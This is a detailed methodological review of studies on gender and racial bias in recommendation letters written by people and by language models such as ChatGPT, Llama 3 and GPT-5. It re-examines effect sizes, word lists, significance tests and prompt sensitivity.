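In Madera and colleagues' study, the correlation between gender and words about other people was −0.28 before any adjustment. But applicants with more publications had letters with fewer of these words (a correlation of −0.33), and so did applicants with more postdoctoral years, who were more often men. After adjusting for the application and the letter writer's gender, the coefficient was −0.12. The −0.28 and −0.12 come from different calculations and aren't strictly comparable, but more than half of the original gap seems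 to be due to things other than writers describing women and men with the same record differently.

Adjustment can also make a gap appear. The unadjusted correlation between gender and agentic adjectives was 0.11 and not significant. The study found the β of 0.16 only after the adjustments.

Each study could adjust only for what was in the file. Trix and Psenka had no measure of the applicants' records. Lin and colleagues checked that exam scores and activities were similar, and Feldman and colleagues compared exam scores and research output. These measures don't show how someone treats colleagues, and a CV rarely does either. Madera and colleagues acknowledge that their controls give some assurance that research productivity doesn't explain the gap in agentic words, but that they had few comparable controls for communal words. If the women in the sample spent more time helping students,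 a letter that mentions it is accurate. They add that writers may see a man and a woman as equally warm but feel more comfortable mentioning the woman's warmth. Each sentence would then be true, but the letters would still be biased because they left out the man's warmth.

UConn's *LOR Workshop Bibliography* (2020) summarises a study in which letters for students accepted into a programme described their productivity with more certainty, while letters for rejected students had more positive emotion and more tentative statements. Letters for male and female applicants differed in a similar way, although their grade point averages did not differ significantly. Students with the same grades can still differ in the research they have produced, so similar grades don't rule out a real difference in productivity.

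The letter writers also differed in Madera and colleagues' archive, where women wrote about 36% of the letters for female applicants and 23% of those for male applicants. Women may write differently from men regardless of the applicant. In *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation*, a study of applications to master's programmes in computing and data science, letters by women were 5% longer and 6% more positive than letters by men. An analysis that ignores the writer's gender would attribute some of that difference to the applicant. Some applicants also draft their own letters for the recommender to sign. KevinMD's post suggests that men may promote themselves more confidently when they do, but cites no study of this. If men do, part of any gap would come from how applicants describe themselves.

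Trix and Psenka had only the letters of people who got the job, so the gap they found may differ from the gap among all applicants. If the school demanded more of women, the women it hired would have had unusually strong letters, and the gap among all applicants would have been wider. If it preferred women who did not threaten the men in charge, as Trix and Psenka also suggest, the women it hired might have had weaker letters than the women it turned down.

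These problems affect null results as well. Equal letters show equal treatment only if the applicants were equally good. In the cardiothoracic study, men and women had the same research output and about equally agentic letters, but men scored on average at the 61st percentile of the in-training exam and women at the 51st. These records don't establish whether the letters were generous to the women or the exam understated their ability. A written exam may be a poor guide to how good a surgeon is, and women who persist in a field with so few of them may well be better than their scores suggest.

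Experiments provide the best evidence that gender itself can affect people's wording, because they hold the record constant. *Why so Few, Still?* describes one in which 238 psychologists reviewed a CV and made four times as many doubt-raising comments when it carried a woman's name as when the identical CV carried a man's. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, students described men as more agentic than women in career plans based on matching biographies.

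In both experiments, though, people wrote about someone they had never met. A supervisor who has worked with a student for two years knows much more about them and may rely less on a stereotype, so the experiments could overstate the bias in ordinary letters. The experiments are closer to the situation of a language model, which also has no information about the person beyond the prompt.

### How strong and how general the pattern is

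Among studies that used word lists and adjusted for the applicant's record, the best-documented gap is about a third of a standard deviation and comes from one psychology department. Studies that relied on readers' judgements have found larger gaps, such as the doubled share of letters with doubt-raisers and the halved chance of an excellent letter. Readers can recognise a lukewarm letter that a word list would miss, but their own expectations can also affect their judgements. Neither method has found a gap that appears in every field.

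Feldman and colleagues suggest that results vary partly because working alongside women might protect against bias. Reviews of letters for paediatric surgery and surgical oncology, where relatively many fellows are women (50% and 33%), found no meaningful difference by gender. The other studies don't fit this explanation well. The review of orthopaedic letters found no significant bias, although only about 20% of orthopaedic residents are women, and Madera and colleagues found a gender gap in a psychology department where 46% of the applicants were women.

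The age of the letters may be a better explanation. The letters in the two studies that did most to establish the stereotype date from 1992–1995 and 1998–2006, while the cardiothoracic letters date from 2015–2020 and the ophthalmology letters from 2017–2018. Writers may have changed their habits, perhaps because universities now publish advice on avoiding gendered language. But the older letters were for faculty posts and most of the newer ones are for doctors in training, so the two groups differ in purpose as well as age. The main exception is the study by Bernstein and colleagues, which found no bias on the standard lists in recent letters for academic jobs.

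The critics' claim that models inherit a pattern from people could be true even if the human writers were unbiased. A model trained on letters in which women are more often called "compassionate" can learn that association even if the word was accurate for every one of those women. The model is biased when it applies the association to a new person whose record gives no reason for it. The reformers' argument does depend on human bias, because a tool can improve on human letters only where the writers are unfair. The evidence of such unfairness is good enough to justify testing a tool, but too uneven to assume that a typical supervisor's letter needs correcting.

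## Whether models write different letters for men and women with the same record

Experiments on language models avoid the main weakness of letter archives, because the researcher controls all the information about each person. Three teams ran such experiments on models released between late 2022 and 2024, and all three teams found differences by gender.

| Experiment | Models | Letters | Information in the prompt |
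|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, bare descriptions | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 120 | Name, gender, age, occupation |
| Wan and colleagues, biographies | ChatGPT and Alpaca | 6,028 and 4,228 | Two paragraphs of a biography |
| Kaplan and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5, mid-2023 | 1,400 | First name and purpose of the letter |
| Wan and Chang | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, late 2023), Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 2,400 prompts per model, run three times | Name, gender, race, age, occupation |

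Only the biography experiment gave the models a record to work from. In the other experiments, the man and the woman were equal because the prompt listed no achievements for either, so the model had to invent them.

### Letters from a bare description

Wan and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for a "detailed reference letter" for either Kelly or Joseph. Each prompt stated the person's gender, one of five ages from 20 to 60, and one of 12 occupations, such as student, chef or athlete. ChatGPT wrote one letter for each of the 120 combinations. The researchers then counted the words from nine lists in the letters and calculated an odds ratio for each list. A ratio above 1 means the words were more typical of Joseph's letters.

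| Word list | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

The order of the lists fits the stereotype well, but most of the ratios are close to 1. The odds of an agentic word were 18% higher in Joseph's letters, and the odds of a communal word were 9% lower.

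Wan and colleagues call these associations significant, but they report no significance test for them. The agentic list has only ten entries, so it may have matched few words in the letters. If it matched an average of one word in each of Kelly's 60 letters, an odds ratio of 1.18 would mean about 60 matches for Kelly and 71 for Joseph. Chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

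Individual letters don't always follow the pattern. One letter for Joseph calls him "dedicated, hardworking, and reliable", the kind of praise for effort that Trix and Psenka found more often in letters for women. The same letter claims the writer has worked with Joseph for over 15 years, although the prompt gave only his age, gender and job.

### Letters from the same biography

Wan and colleagues used Wikipedia biographies for their main experiment. They took two paragraphs about a person's career and private life, replaced the name with a random male or female one, and changed the pronouns to match, so the male and female candidates had the same films, books and prizes. They then told the model that it was a "prestigious" member of the person's profession and asked it to write a recommendation letter from the biography.

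ChatGPT wrote a usable letter every time, 3,014 for each gender. Alpaca, an open model from Stanford, wrote one for 70% of the prompts. The researchers dropped two other open models, Vicuna and StableLM, which wrote usable letters only 8% and 25% of the time, respectively.

The swap was a little crude. One of Alpaca's letters recommends a "Christoph Walters" for his role as "Shug Walters" in *The Color Purple*. The character is Shug Avery, played by Margaret Avery, so replacing the actress's surname seems to have renamed the character too. The film titles stayed in the text, and a model might have identified the real person from them. Both versions of a biography contained the same clues, so this can't easily explain a gap between men and women, but it may have reduced the effect of the new name.

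The researchers then used classifiers to find the share of agentic, positive and formal sentences in each letter. They report t-values, which can be converted to effect sizes if the two groups are equally large:

*d* ≈ 2*t* ÷ √*N*

Here *N* is the total number of letters. For agency in ChatGPT's letters, this gives 2 × 10.47 ÷ √6,028, or 0.27. The calculation assumes equal groups, which is correct for ChatGPT but may not be for Alpaca, since it may have failed more often for one gender.

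| Higher in letters for men | ChatGPT: *t* | ChatGPT: *d* | Alpaca: *t* | Alpaca: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that men's letters scored significantly higher on all three measures, but they used one-sided tests and accepted any p-value below 0.1. By the usual standard, letters for men and women did not differ significantly in formality for ChatGPT or in positivity for Alpaca. The difference in agency does meet that standard, as chance would almost never produce a t-statistic above 8.

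An effect size of 0.27 is still hard to see in a single letter. In a random pair of ChatGPT's letters, one for a man and one for a woman, the man's would have the higher agency score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Wan and Chang later rescored letters from this experiment with their more accurate classifier and found that 57.5% of the sentences were agentic in letters for men and 55.2% in letters for women. If each letter has 15 sentences, men get one extra agentic sentence in about every three letters.

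A supervisor comparing two drafts would be unlikely to notice this difference, but a selection committee that reads hundreds of letters would, on average, see men described in slightly more agentic terms.

The words most typical of each gender fit the stereotype less consistently than the agency scores do. The ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women include "warm" and "emotional", but the ten for men include "respectful", "humble", "generous" and "kind", which are not agentic. The nouns most typical of the letters for women include "beauty" and "delight", but also "trailblazer", "force" and "icon".

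Wan and colleagues checked these lists with WEAT, which tests whether words appear in contexts similar to those of, for example, male or female names. The test linked the women's words to female stereotypes. However, they ran it only on words they had already placed in one of their nine categories, so it provides little information about the other words.

The people in the biographies were also an unusual group. 61% were comedians, writers or actors, and most of the rest were dancers, models, podcasters or chefs. A letter for an actress may mention beauty for reasons that don't apply to an accountant. The result is still good evidence that these two language models wrote differently about men and women with the same record, but the size of the gap could be quite different for students or office workers.

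### Content that the biographies did not support

A recommendation letter usually goes beyond the facts its writer was given. Wan and colleagues tested whether the models' writing became more stereotyped when it did this. They used a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another, to compare each sentence of a letter with the whole biography. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if it did not follow from the biography.

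The researchers then compared how agentic, positive and formal the hallucinated sentences were with the full letters. They tested whether the hallucinated sentences scored lower on each measure for women and higher for men, and treated a significant result in either test as evidence that hallucination amplifies bias.

| | p-value for women (test: lower than full letter) | p-value for men (test: higher than full letter) | Likely direction for both |
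|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agency | < 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower |
| ChatGPT, positivity | 1.00 | < 0.001 | Higher |
| ChatGPT, formality | 1.00 | < 0.001 | Higher |
| Alpaca, agency | < 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower |
| Alpaca, positivity | 0.99 | < 0.001 | Higher |
| Alpaca, formality | < 0.001 | 1.00 | Lower |

A p-value close to 1 in these one-sided tests means that the difference was in the opposite direction from the one tested. So in all six rows, the hallucinated sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for women and men.

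Hallucination amplifies the bias only if the gender gap is wider in the hallucinated sentences than in the full letters. Suppose 60% of sentences are agentic in full letters for men and 57% in those for women, and the shares among hallucinated sentences are 50% and 47%. The gap is three points in both cases. With enough letters, the test comparing women's hallucinated sentences with their full letters would still find a significant drop from 57% to 47%, and the researchers would count it as amplification. They did not report comparing the two gaps, so their claim that hallucination makes the bias worse remains unproven.

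The category of hallucinated sentences is also very broad. It includes sentences like "I recommend her without reservation," which doesn't follow from any biography but isn't a false claim about the candidate. Every letter contains sentences of this kind, which may be why ChatGPT's hallucinated sentences were more positive and more formal than the rest.

The individual examples are still a good reason to check a draft. In one pair of letters based on the same biography, ChatGPT wrote of the woman's "easygoing nature" and of the man's "natural talent". The researchers picked such pairs by hand, so they don't show how common the contrast is. But a supervisor who signed either letter would be vouching for a quality the biography did not mention.

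### Two hundred names and six prompts

Kaplan and colleagues used 200 American first names instead of two, 100 male and 100 female. Five research assistants entered each name into six prompts on ChatGPT's ordinary website, opening a new private browser session for every letter. This produced 1,200 letters in May and June 2023, four of which they redid in July because of misspelt names. Another 200 letters, for Mary and James, brought the total to 1,400.

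The researchers preregistered the study, putting their predictions and methods on record in advance. They expected no gender differences in letters for a research position. For an early career award and a kind colleague award, they expected more agentic words for men and more communal words for women. They also wrote a longer version of each prompt. For each prompt, they compared the letters on up to 28 word-list measures, with a false-discovery correction.

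| Letter for | Agentic words | Communal words | "Words to avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research position | No difference | No difference | More for women |
| Early career award | More for men | No difference | No difference |
| Kind colleague award | More for men | More for women | More for women |
| Research position in Colorado | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Outstanding biological scientist career achievement and innovation award | More for women | More for women | No difference |
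| Hardworking and compassionate colleague of the year award | More for women | More for women | More for women |

Kaplan and colleagues report more "communal or doubt-raising language" for women on four of the six prompts. On three of these, letters for women used more communal words. On the fourth, they used more "words to avoid", a list from published advice to letter writers that includes "hardworking" and "helpful". After the correction, letters for men did not contain significantly more words from either list on any prompt, so the significant differences in communal words were at least all in the same direction.

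The gender difference in agentic words varied by prompt. Letters for men had more agentic words on the two short award prompts, while letters for women had more on the two long ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that prompt length may have contributed. But adding "in Colorado" to the research prompt also made it longer, and agentic words did not differ by gender with or without it. The long award prompts also added content, such as "innovation" and "compassionate", so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the new words.

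On both long award prompts, letters for women had more agentic words and more communal words than letters for men. Word-list counts can show both differences because the two lists are counted separately, but an agency classifier has to label every sentence as either agentic or communal. If a letter has 10 agentic sentences out of 15 and the model adds two warm ones, the agentic share drops from 67% to 59% without the loss of any agentic sentences. The gap that Wan and colleagues found could therefore come partly from extra warmth towards women, with little or no loss of praise for their leadership. The study's scores can't distinguish extra warmth from reduced praise for leadership.

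Two of the LIWC categories that Kaplan and colleagues chose as signs of doubt were negations, such as "not", and tentative words, such as "may". On five of the six prompts, ChatGPT's letters for women had significantly fewer words from one of these categories, so "doubt-raising" is a misleading name for the finding. Neither category is a perfect measure of doubt. For example, "she never misses a deadline" contains a negation but is a compliment. Still, the results show no sign of the pattern that Trix and Psenka found in letters written by people, where doubt-raisers were twice as common in letters for women. Kaplan and colleagues also had to abandon their measure of emotional tone, because ChatGPT's letters were so positive that almost all of them had the top score.

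The researchers put more weight on "clout", which was higher for women on five prompts and had the largest effects. They suggest that it reflects a paternalistic tone in writing about women. A simpler explanation could be that ChatGPT wrote "she" where it would have repeated a man's name. Letters for women also had more personal pronouns on four prompts and more "social referents" on five. The researchers give "family" and "friend" as examples of social referents, but the category almost certainly includes "he" and "she" as well. In the letters that Mao and colleagues collected, it covered about 10% of all words, far more than mentions of family and friends could account for. Social words raise the clout score, so writing "she" more often would raise all three measures. The three findings may therefore reflect a single difference in pronoun use, which may have little to do with status.

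With 100 letters per gender, a difference needs an effect size of about 0.28 to be significant, and a larger one after the correction. The significant differences in this study were therefore at least as large as the average agency gap in Wan and colleagues' letters. But significant results in a small study tend to overestimate the true effects, because such a study detects a modest effect mainly when chance has exaggerated it.

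The wording also differed with the name far more often than chance would explain. Letters for a research position differed on 14 of 27 measures, when one or two would be expected by chance. Letters from the longest kind-colleague prompt differed on 24 of 28, but only 10 of those differences were in the direction the researchers had predicted from the stereotype.

The research assistants used the early career award prompt to generate 100 letters each for Mary and James. On this prompt, letters for the 100 female names had fewer agentic words than letters for the 100 male names, but Mary's letters had more than James's. A study that used only Mary and James would have reached the opposite conclusion about agentic language. The Kelly and Joseph experiment had this weakness, since it used only one name for each gender.

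ChatGPT's output may also have changed from one batch to the next. When the researchers split James's 100 letters into four groups of 25, the amount of variation differed between the groups on 12 of the word-list measures, even though the name and prompt were the same. Something other than the name, perhaps an update to the model, may have affected the letters. If the assistants did not mix male and female names evenly over each day's work, such a change could look like a gender difference.

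Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the stereotype with letters for the early career award. Abigail's praises her "humility, and willingness to help others", while Nicholas's credits him with "groundbreaking discoveries". The prompt mentioned no work of any kind, so the model made the discoveries up. A supervisor would probably delete them, but Abigail's humility is easier to leave in because it sounds plausible and nobody can check it.

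### Race and gender together

Wan and Chang tested race as well as gender. The current version of their benchmark, LABE (Language Agency Bias Evaluation), dates from 2025 and covers biographies, professor reviews and recommendation letters. Each letter prompt gives a name and a description such as "a 30 year old Black female chef". The prompts use five names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and the same 12 occupations and five ages that Wan and colleagues used. The names, which include Emily, Keisha, Carlos and Wei, came from ChatGPT.

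All three models used a larger share of agentic sentences in letters for men. The difference was 4.7 percentage points for ChatGPT, 5.4 for Mistral and 4.7 for Llama 3, or about 0.7 to 0.8 more agentic sentences in a 15-sentence letter.

Wan and Chang report averages without the spread between letters, so the effect sizes have to be estimated. Agency scores in Hossain and colleagues' career plans had a spread of about 16 points. If the letters varied as much, the effect sizes would be about 0.3, close to the 0.27 from the biography experiment. With 3,600 letters per gender for each model, chance would be very unlikely to produce gaps of this size.

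The results for each combination of race and gender were as follows.

| Share of agentic sentences | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59.9% | 54.6% | 62.9% |
| White women | 55.1% | 48.5% | 58.3% |
| Black men | 56.7% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| Black women | 52.3% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Hispanic men | 57.6% | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| Hispanic women | 53.0% | 46.3% | 53.8% |
| Asian men | 57.4% | 54.0% | 60.8% |
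| Asian women | 52.6% | 48.5% | 57.0% |

Every model wrote its most agentic letters for white men. ChatGPT and Llama 3 wrote their least agentic letters for Black women, and Mistral wrote its least agentic for Hispanic women. The gap between white men and Black women was 7.5 points for ChatGPT, 7.2 for Mistral and 10.2 for Llama 3, or between 1.1 and 1.5 sentences in a letter of 15. These gaps are considerably wider than those between men and women overall.

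The exact ranking at the bottom matters less, since ChatGPT's letters for Black, Asian and Hispanic women were within 0.7 points of each other, which could easily be chance. The gap was larger in Llama 3's letters, with those for Black women more than four points below those for Asian women.

Black women's letters appear to be less agentic because the race and gender gaps add up, with no sign of an extra penalty for the combination. Such a penalty would make the gender gap larger among Black people than among white people, but it was smaller for every model. The gap was 4.8 points among white people and 4.4 among Black people for ChatGPT, 6.0 and 2.2 for Mistral, and 4.6 and 3.8 for Llama 3. This suggests that a correction that removed both gaps would also remove most of Black women's disadvantage.

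Wan and Chang nevertheless say that the models show "remarkably higher levels of intersectional bias", meaning bias across combinations of race and gender. This is true of their average over the three kinds of text. For letters, only Llama 3 had a higher score for intersectional bias than for gender bias. ChatGPT scored 32.2 for intersectional bias and 43.6 for gender bias, and Mistral scored 45.6 and 59.1.

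These scores are hard to compare in any case, because they are variances. A variance measures how far the groups lie from their common average, and it depends on the number of groups. Suppose a model's letters differed only by gender, by the amount found for ChatGPT. With the usual formula, the variance across two groups, men and women, would be 43.5. Dividing the same letters into eight groups by race and gender would lower it to 24.9. The percentages in the table are better for comparison.

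The prompts are also unlike most real requests, since few supervisors would tell a chatbot that a candidate is "a 30 year old Black female chef". Stating race and gender explicitly could make a model more or less likely to rely on stereotypes. The experiment shows that these models had different associations with the eight groups, but the gaps may differ when a name is the only clue to race.

### Whether the models are more biased than people

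Wan and Chang also conclude that language models tend to show more gender bias than human writers. For letters, they compare the gaps of 4.7 to 5.4 points with a gap of 2.3 points in a "human" set, but that set consists of the model-written letters from Wan and colleagues' biography experiment.

Wan and Chang acknowledge this. They could not find a large public collection of real letters, so they used these as a stand-in, reasoning that a detailed biography makes the task similar to real letter writing. But a model still wrote them, so Wan and Chang's claim has no human baseline for letters.

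Giving a model more of the candidate's record may roughly halve the gap. The gap was smaller in letters from prompts with a biography than in letters from prompts with almost no information. A model that has a list of films and prizes can fill most of a letter with them, which leaves less room for guesses about character.

This reading is only plausible, because the two sets of letters differ in other ways. The models were different versions, and only the newer prompts stated the person's race. A proper test would ask one model for letters about the same people with and without their records. Mao and colleagues' null results for agentic and communal words fit the idea, since their prompts described each applicant's relationship with the letter writer. But they also used a much newer model, GPT-5, and their study was small.

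The benchmark does have human writing for the other two kinds of text, biographies and professor reviews. For biographies, the gap between men and women was 5.1 points in human texts, 4.2 for ChatGPT, 4.3 for Llama 3 and 5.4 for Mistral, so two of the three models were less biased than people by this measure. The comparison is uneven, though, because the human biographies describe real men and women with different careers, while the models invented theirs from a short description. For professor reviews, all three models had a wider gap than the human texts.

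Archives of real letters are a poor substitute for the missing baseline. In Madera and colleagues' 2009 study, letters for men had more agentic adjectives by about 0.32 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.27 for ChatGPT. But the 2009 figure is for adjectives in letters to a psychology department, while the ChatGPT figure is for whole sentences about people who were mostly entertainers. The similarity therefore doesn't show that models and people are equally biased, and suggests at most that neither gap is enormous.

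### Other fields, genders and languages

Much of the later work on letters comes from medicine. Desai, Wang and colleagues tested letters for promotion in academic surgery and report in *Bias Perpetuates Bias* (2024) that ChatGPT echoes existing gender inequities. This supports the critics in a very different field from the biography experiment, which used actors and comedians. In *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024), Farlow and colleagues studied the same question in letters for residency applications, prompted by earlier findings that letters written by people mention women's appearance and personal lives more often than men's.

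None of the three main experiments included non-binary applicants. Kaplan and colleagues say that testing letters with "they" and "them" is an important next step. Scoring these letters would take care, because a classifier trained on few sentences that use "they" for one person may treat "they led the project" as a statement about a team. The score would then reflect the classifier's error as well as the model's bias.

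The three experiments also used only English prompts. In English, changing a candidate's gender means changing the name and pronouns, while the adjectives stay the same. In Spanish, many adjectives change too, so a hardworking man is "trabajador" and a hardworking woman is "trabajadora". Researchers using a word list with only the masculine forms would count fewer of these words in letters for women, even if the model had praised both candidates in the same way.

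## Whether the differences hold across prompts, word lists and newer models

The clearest gender differences in letters come from models released between 2022 and 2024, and even there the gap in agentic words reversed on some prompts. In October 2025, Mao and colleagues ran a paired test on GPT-5 and found far fewer differences. GPT-5 may treat men and women more alike than the older models did, but the study was much smaller than the earlier ones and could easily have missed a modest gap.

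### Two rounds of letters from GPT-5

Mao and colleagues wrote 30 prompts, each describing a different relationship between a letter writer and an applicant for a residency in orthopaedic surgery. They entered every prompt twice, once with an applicant named Hannah and once with an applicant named Eric. They switched off ChatGPT's memory and deleted each chat to keep one request from influencing the next. Sixteen days later they repeated all 30 pairs with an applicant named Alex, changing only the pronouns within each pair.

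The study reports the share of words in each LIWC category. Multiplying a share by the average length of the letters gives roughly how many words in that category each letter contains, which is easier to picture.

| Words per letter | Eric | Hannah | Alex, "he" | Alex, "she" | Significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 | Neither round |
| Communal | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Neither round |
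| Personal pronouns | 29.9 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 31.2 | Hannah and Eric |
| Auxiliary verbs | 12.7 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 | Hannah and Eric |
| Communication | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Hannah and Eric |
| Prosocial | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 10.3 | Alex |

Eric's and Hannah's letters had almost the same number of agentic and communal words. "Words to avoid", such as "caring" and "warm", made up 1.172% of the text for both. Hannah's letters had about 2.6 more personal pronouns, 1.8 more auxiliary verbs and 0.7 more communication words. Her letters were also five words longer on average, which accounts for about half a pronoun of the 2.6 difference. In the Alex letters, these three gaps almost disappeared, and letters with "she" had 1.7 more prosocial words, such as "loyal" and "dependable".

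Mao and colleagues suggest that a gendered name and pronouns together affect more categories than pronouns alone because they give the model a stronger signal. But the gap in prosocial words was close to zero for Hannah and Eric, when by this explanation it should have been at least as large as the gap for the two versions of Alex.

They also suggest that the additional auxiliary verbs in Hannah's letters may be a sign of hedging. But the category includes "has" and "is" as well as "can", and "she has led two studies" isn't hedged. Their own count of tentative words, such as "may" and "almost", was slightly lower for Hannah than for Eric.

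### How many differences chance would produce

Chance would produce an average of 1.5 significant results in each round of 30 comparisons. Mao and colleagues found three in the round with Hannah and Eric and one in the round with Alex. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce three or more in one round about 19% of the time, and four or more across both rounds about 35% of the time. These percentages are rough because the categories overlap.

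The published p-values are enough to apply a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The following thresholds are not from the paper and treat each round as a separate set of 30 tests.

| Round | Category | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah and Eric | Personal pronouns | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| Hannah and Eric | Auxiliary verbs | 0.045 | 0.0033 |
| Hannah and Eric | Communication | 0.047 | 0.0050 |
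| Alex | Prosocial | 0.003 | 0.0017 |

None of the four results passes, and neither does any other comparison in the study.

Prosocial words pass the correction only if the two controls, the counts of male and female words, are included as tests. There are then 32 tests, and the controls have the two smallest p-values, so prosocial words rank third and pass the threshold of 3 ÷ 32 × 0.05, or 0.0047. But letters about women predictably contain "her" more often than letters about men. Including tests whose outcomes are known in advance makes the correction more lenient without adding evidence, so it is better to leave the controls out.

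The correction may have been too strict for the prosocial result, which would have passed if the researchers had chosen only about 15 categories in advance. Prosocial words would have been a sensible choice because they are close to the communal stereotype. A better reason to doubt the result is that the same 30 prompts produced no such gap for Hannah and Eric.

In *GenderBench*, a set of 14 tests of gender bias, Pikuliak (2025) suggests that the field probably favours positive findings. Tasks on which models do well get little attention, and researchers may keep adjusting an experiment until it shows bias. There is no sign that Mao and colleagues did this, and they published their null results in full. But in their abstract they report four differences that chance could explain and don't mention that agentic and communal words did not differ. Preregistration, which *What's in a Name?* used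 for its 2023 letters, makes it easier to tell predicted differences from ones found by chance.

### What 30 pairs cannot detect

The study could reliably detect only medium or larger effects (0.53 or more). It had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27, the size of the agency gap in ChatGPT's letters from 2023, and would have needed roughly 110 pairs to raise that chance to 80%. GPT-5 could therefore have an agency gap of the same size that the study would probably have missed.

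For Hannah and Eric, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in agentic words runs from about one more word per letter for Eric to 0.7 more for Hannah. For Alex, it runs from about 0.6 more words per letter with "he" to 1.2 more with "she". These intervals, calculated from the published averages and p-values, make a gap of two or three agentic words per letter unlikely under these prompts. But the 2023 gap of about one additional agentic sentence in every three letters is well within them.

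The "authenticity" score shows how a small study can make a model look neutral. LIWC gives a high score to text that seems spontaneous. Mao and colleagues cite a study of orthopaedic letters in which male writers used more authentic language for male applicants. In GPT-5's letters, Mao and colleagues found no significant difference, and they suggest that ChatGPT may be more neutral than people. Yet letters for men scored higher in both rounds, by 2.4 and 3.0 points, or effect sizes of about 0.21 and 0.26. These differences could be chance, but they are close to the size of the 2023 agency gap, and a study with 30 pairs is too small to distinguish a real difference of that size from chance.

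Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed subtle differences, and argue that such differences are less likely to influence readers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

A larger test would take little extra work, since the researchers already have the prompts. Generating ten letters per prompt for each gender would average out much of the random variation between drafts. It would also show whether a difference appears under most prompts or comes from a few of them, which is impossible to tell from one letter per prompt. The researchers would still need new prompts to learn whether the result applies more widely.

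### What the word lists count

Even a reliable difference in a LIWC category may not mean what the category's name implies. The researchers suggest that the extra personal pronouns in Hannah's letters may draw attention to her gender. But personal pronouns also include "I", "my" and "our", which don't indicate her gender.

The study's control categories help separate gendered pronouns from other pronouns. Words on the male list made up 6.03% of Eric's letters, and words on the female list made up 6.35% of Hannah's. Almost all of these were probably "he", "his", "she" and "her". If so, only about half of the 2.6 additional pronouns refer to Hannah. The other half are words like "I" and "my", so her letters also mention the writer or other people slightly more often. The pattern is different in the Alex letters, where those with "she" had about 1.7 more gendered words than those with "he" but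 0.9 fewer of the other pronouns.

Pronouns almost certainly also count as "social referents", or words that refer to people. Eric's letters had about 32 such words each, and "he" and "his" alone could account for about 18 of them.

Social words also count towards clout, so a single pronoun can raise three scores. If a 300-word letter uses "he" in three places instead of repeating "Mark", its scores for personal pronouns and social referents each rise by one percentage point. Its clout score also rises, although the letter attributes no more authority to Mark.

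The results in *What's in a Name?* fit this explanation closely. Letters for women scored higher on both clout and social referents for the same five prompts. For the sixth, the long prompt about a hardworking and compassionate colleague, letters for women had fewer social referents and personal pronouns, and their clout scores were no longer higher. Leaving out the pronouns would show whether any of the clout gap remained.

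The clout gap disappeared in GPT-5's letters. The averages were 74.4 for Eric and 74.9 for Hannah, and 73.5 and 73.3 for the two versions of Alex. The newer model could explain this, but the prompts also differed. The 2023 prompts gave only a first name, so ChatGPT had to infer the pronouns and may have repeated the name where the gender was unclear. Mao and colleagues supplied the pronouns, which removed most of the need to avoid them.

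The list of communication words includes "writing", so a letter that opens with "I am writing to recommend" probably counts as having one communication word whoever it is about. Mao and colleagues removed only greetings and signatures from the letters. Because the averages are only 1.8 and 2.5 communication words, a good part of the gap could arise if this opening were more common in one group's letters. The researchers interpret the gap as a more relational picture of women, but that holds only if the words describe the applicant.

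Some measures can't show a difference between letters for men and women. "Emotional tone" runs from 1 to 99, and GPT-5's letters averaged about 97 for both Eric and Hannah. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this measure in 2023, but Mao and colleagues kept it and list the equal scores among the similarities. However, almost any enthusiastic letter would score near the maximum, including one that praised a woman only for her kindness.

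Word lists with similar purposes can give different results for the same letters. Prosocial words were more common in the letters that used "she" for Alex, but communal words were not significantly more common (0.94% compared with 0.92%), nor were the "words to avoid" (1.17% and 1.11%). All three lists are meant to measure warmth or helpfulness, so if the model had described women as generally warmer, at least one of the other two should have shown a clearer difference. A gap in one list may come from a few words that the model uses often, and the quickest way to check would be to read the letters.

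### Small changes in the prompt

The two rounds by Mao and colleagues differed in little more than the applicant's name. Supervisors' requests vary far more in their instructions, level of detail and tone.

Gao and Kreiss measured how much small changes can matter when models choose a pronoun. For each pair of prompts, they calculated:

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

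The shift between two prompts is half the sum of the absolute changes in each pronoun's probability. Suppose a model gives "he" 70%, "she" 20% and "they" 10%, and rewording the prompt changes this to 30%, 20% and 50%. The shift is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4), or 0.4, because 40 percentage points moved from "he" to "they". Most of the six models had an average shift of around 0.5, though Llama 3.1 8B was much more stable. Mentioning gender usually had a stronger effect than adding an instruction.

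Counting the pronouns the models chose showed larger shifts than comparing the pronouns' probabilities. If a model always picks the likelier pronoun, a drop in the probability of "he" from 51% to 49% changes every answer from "he" to "she". Two studies could therefore report very different amounts of bias in the same model if they use different measures.

Gao and Kreiss repeated published bias tests, and in one of them they added only the words "Gender Bias Test:" before each prompt. On one set of questions, the bias score fell from 0.85 to 0.24 for the model Flan-T5-xl and from 0.42 to −0.10 for the smaller Flan-T5-large. All eight scores they report for this test fell, but only two changed sign, both for Flan-T5-large.

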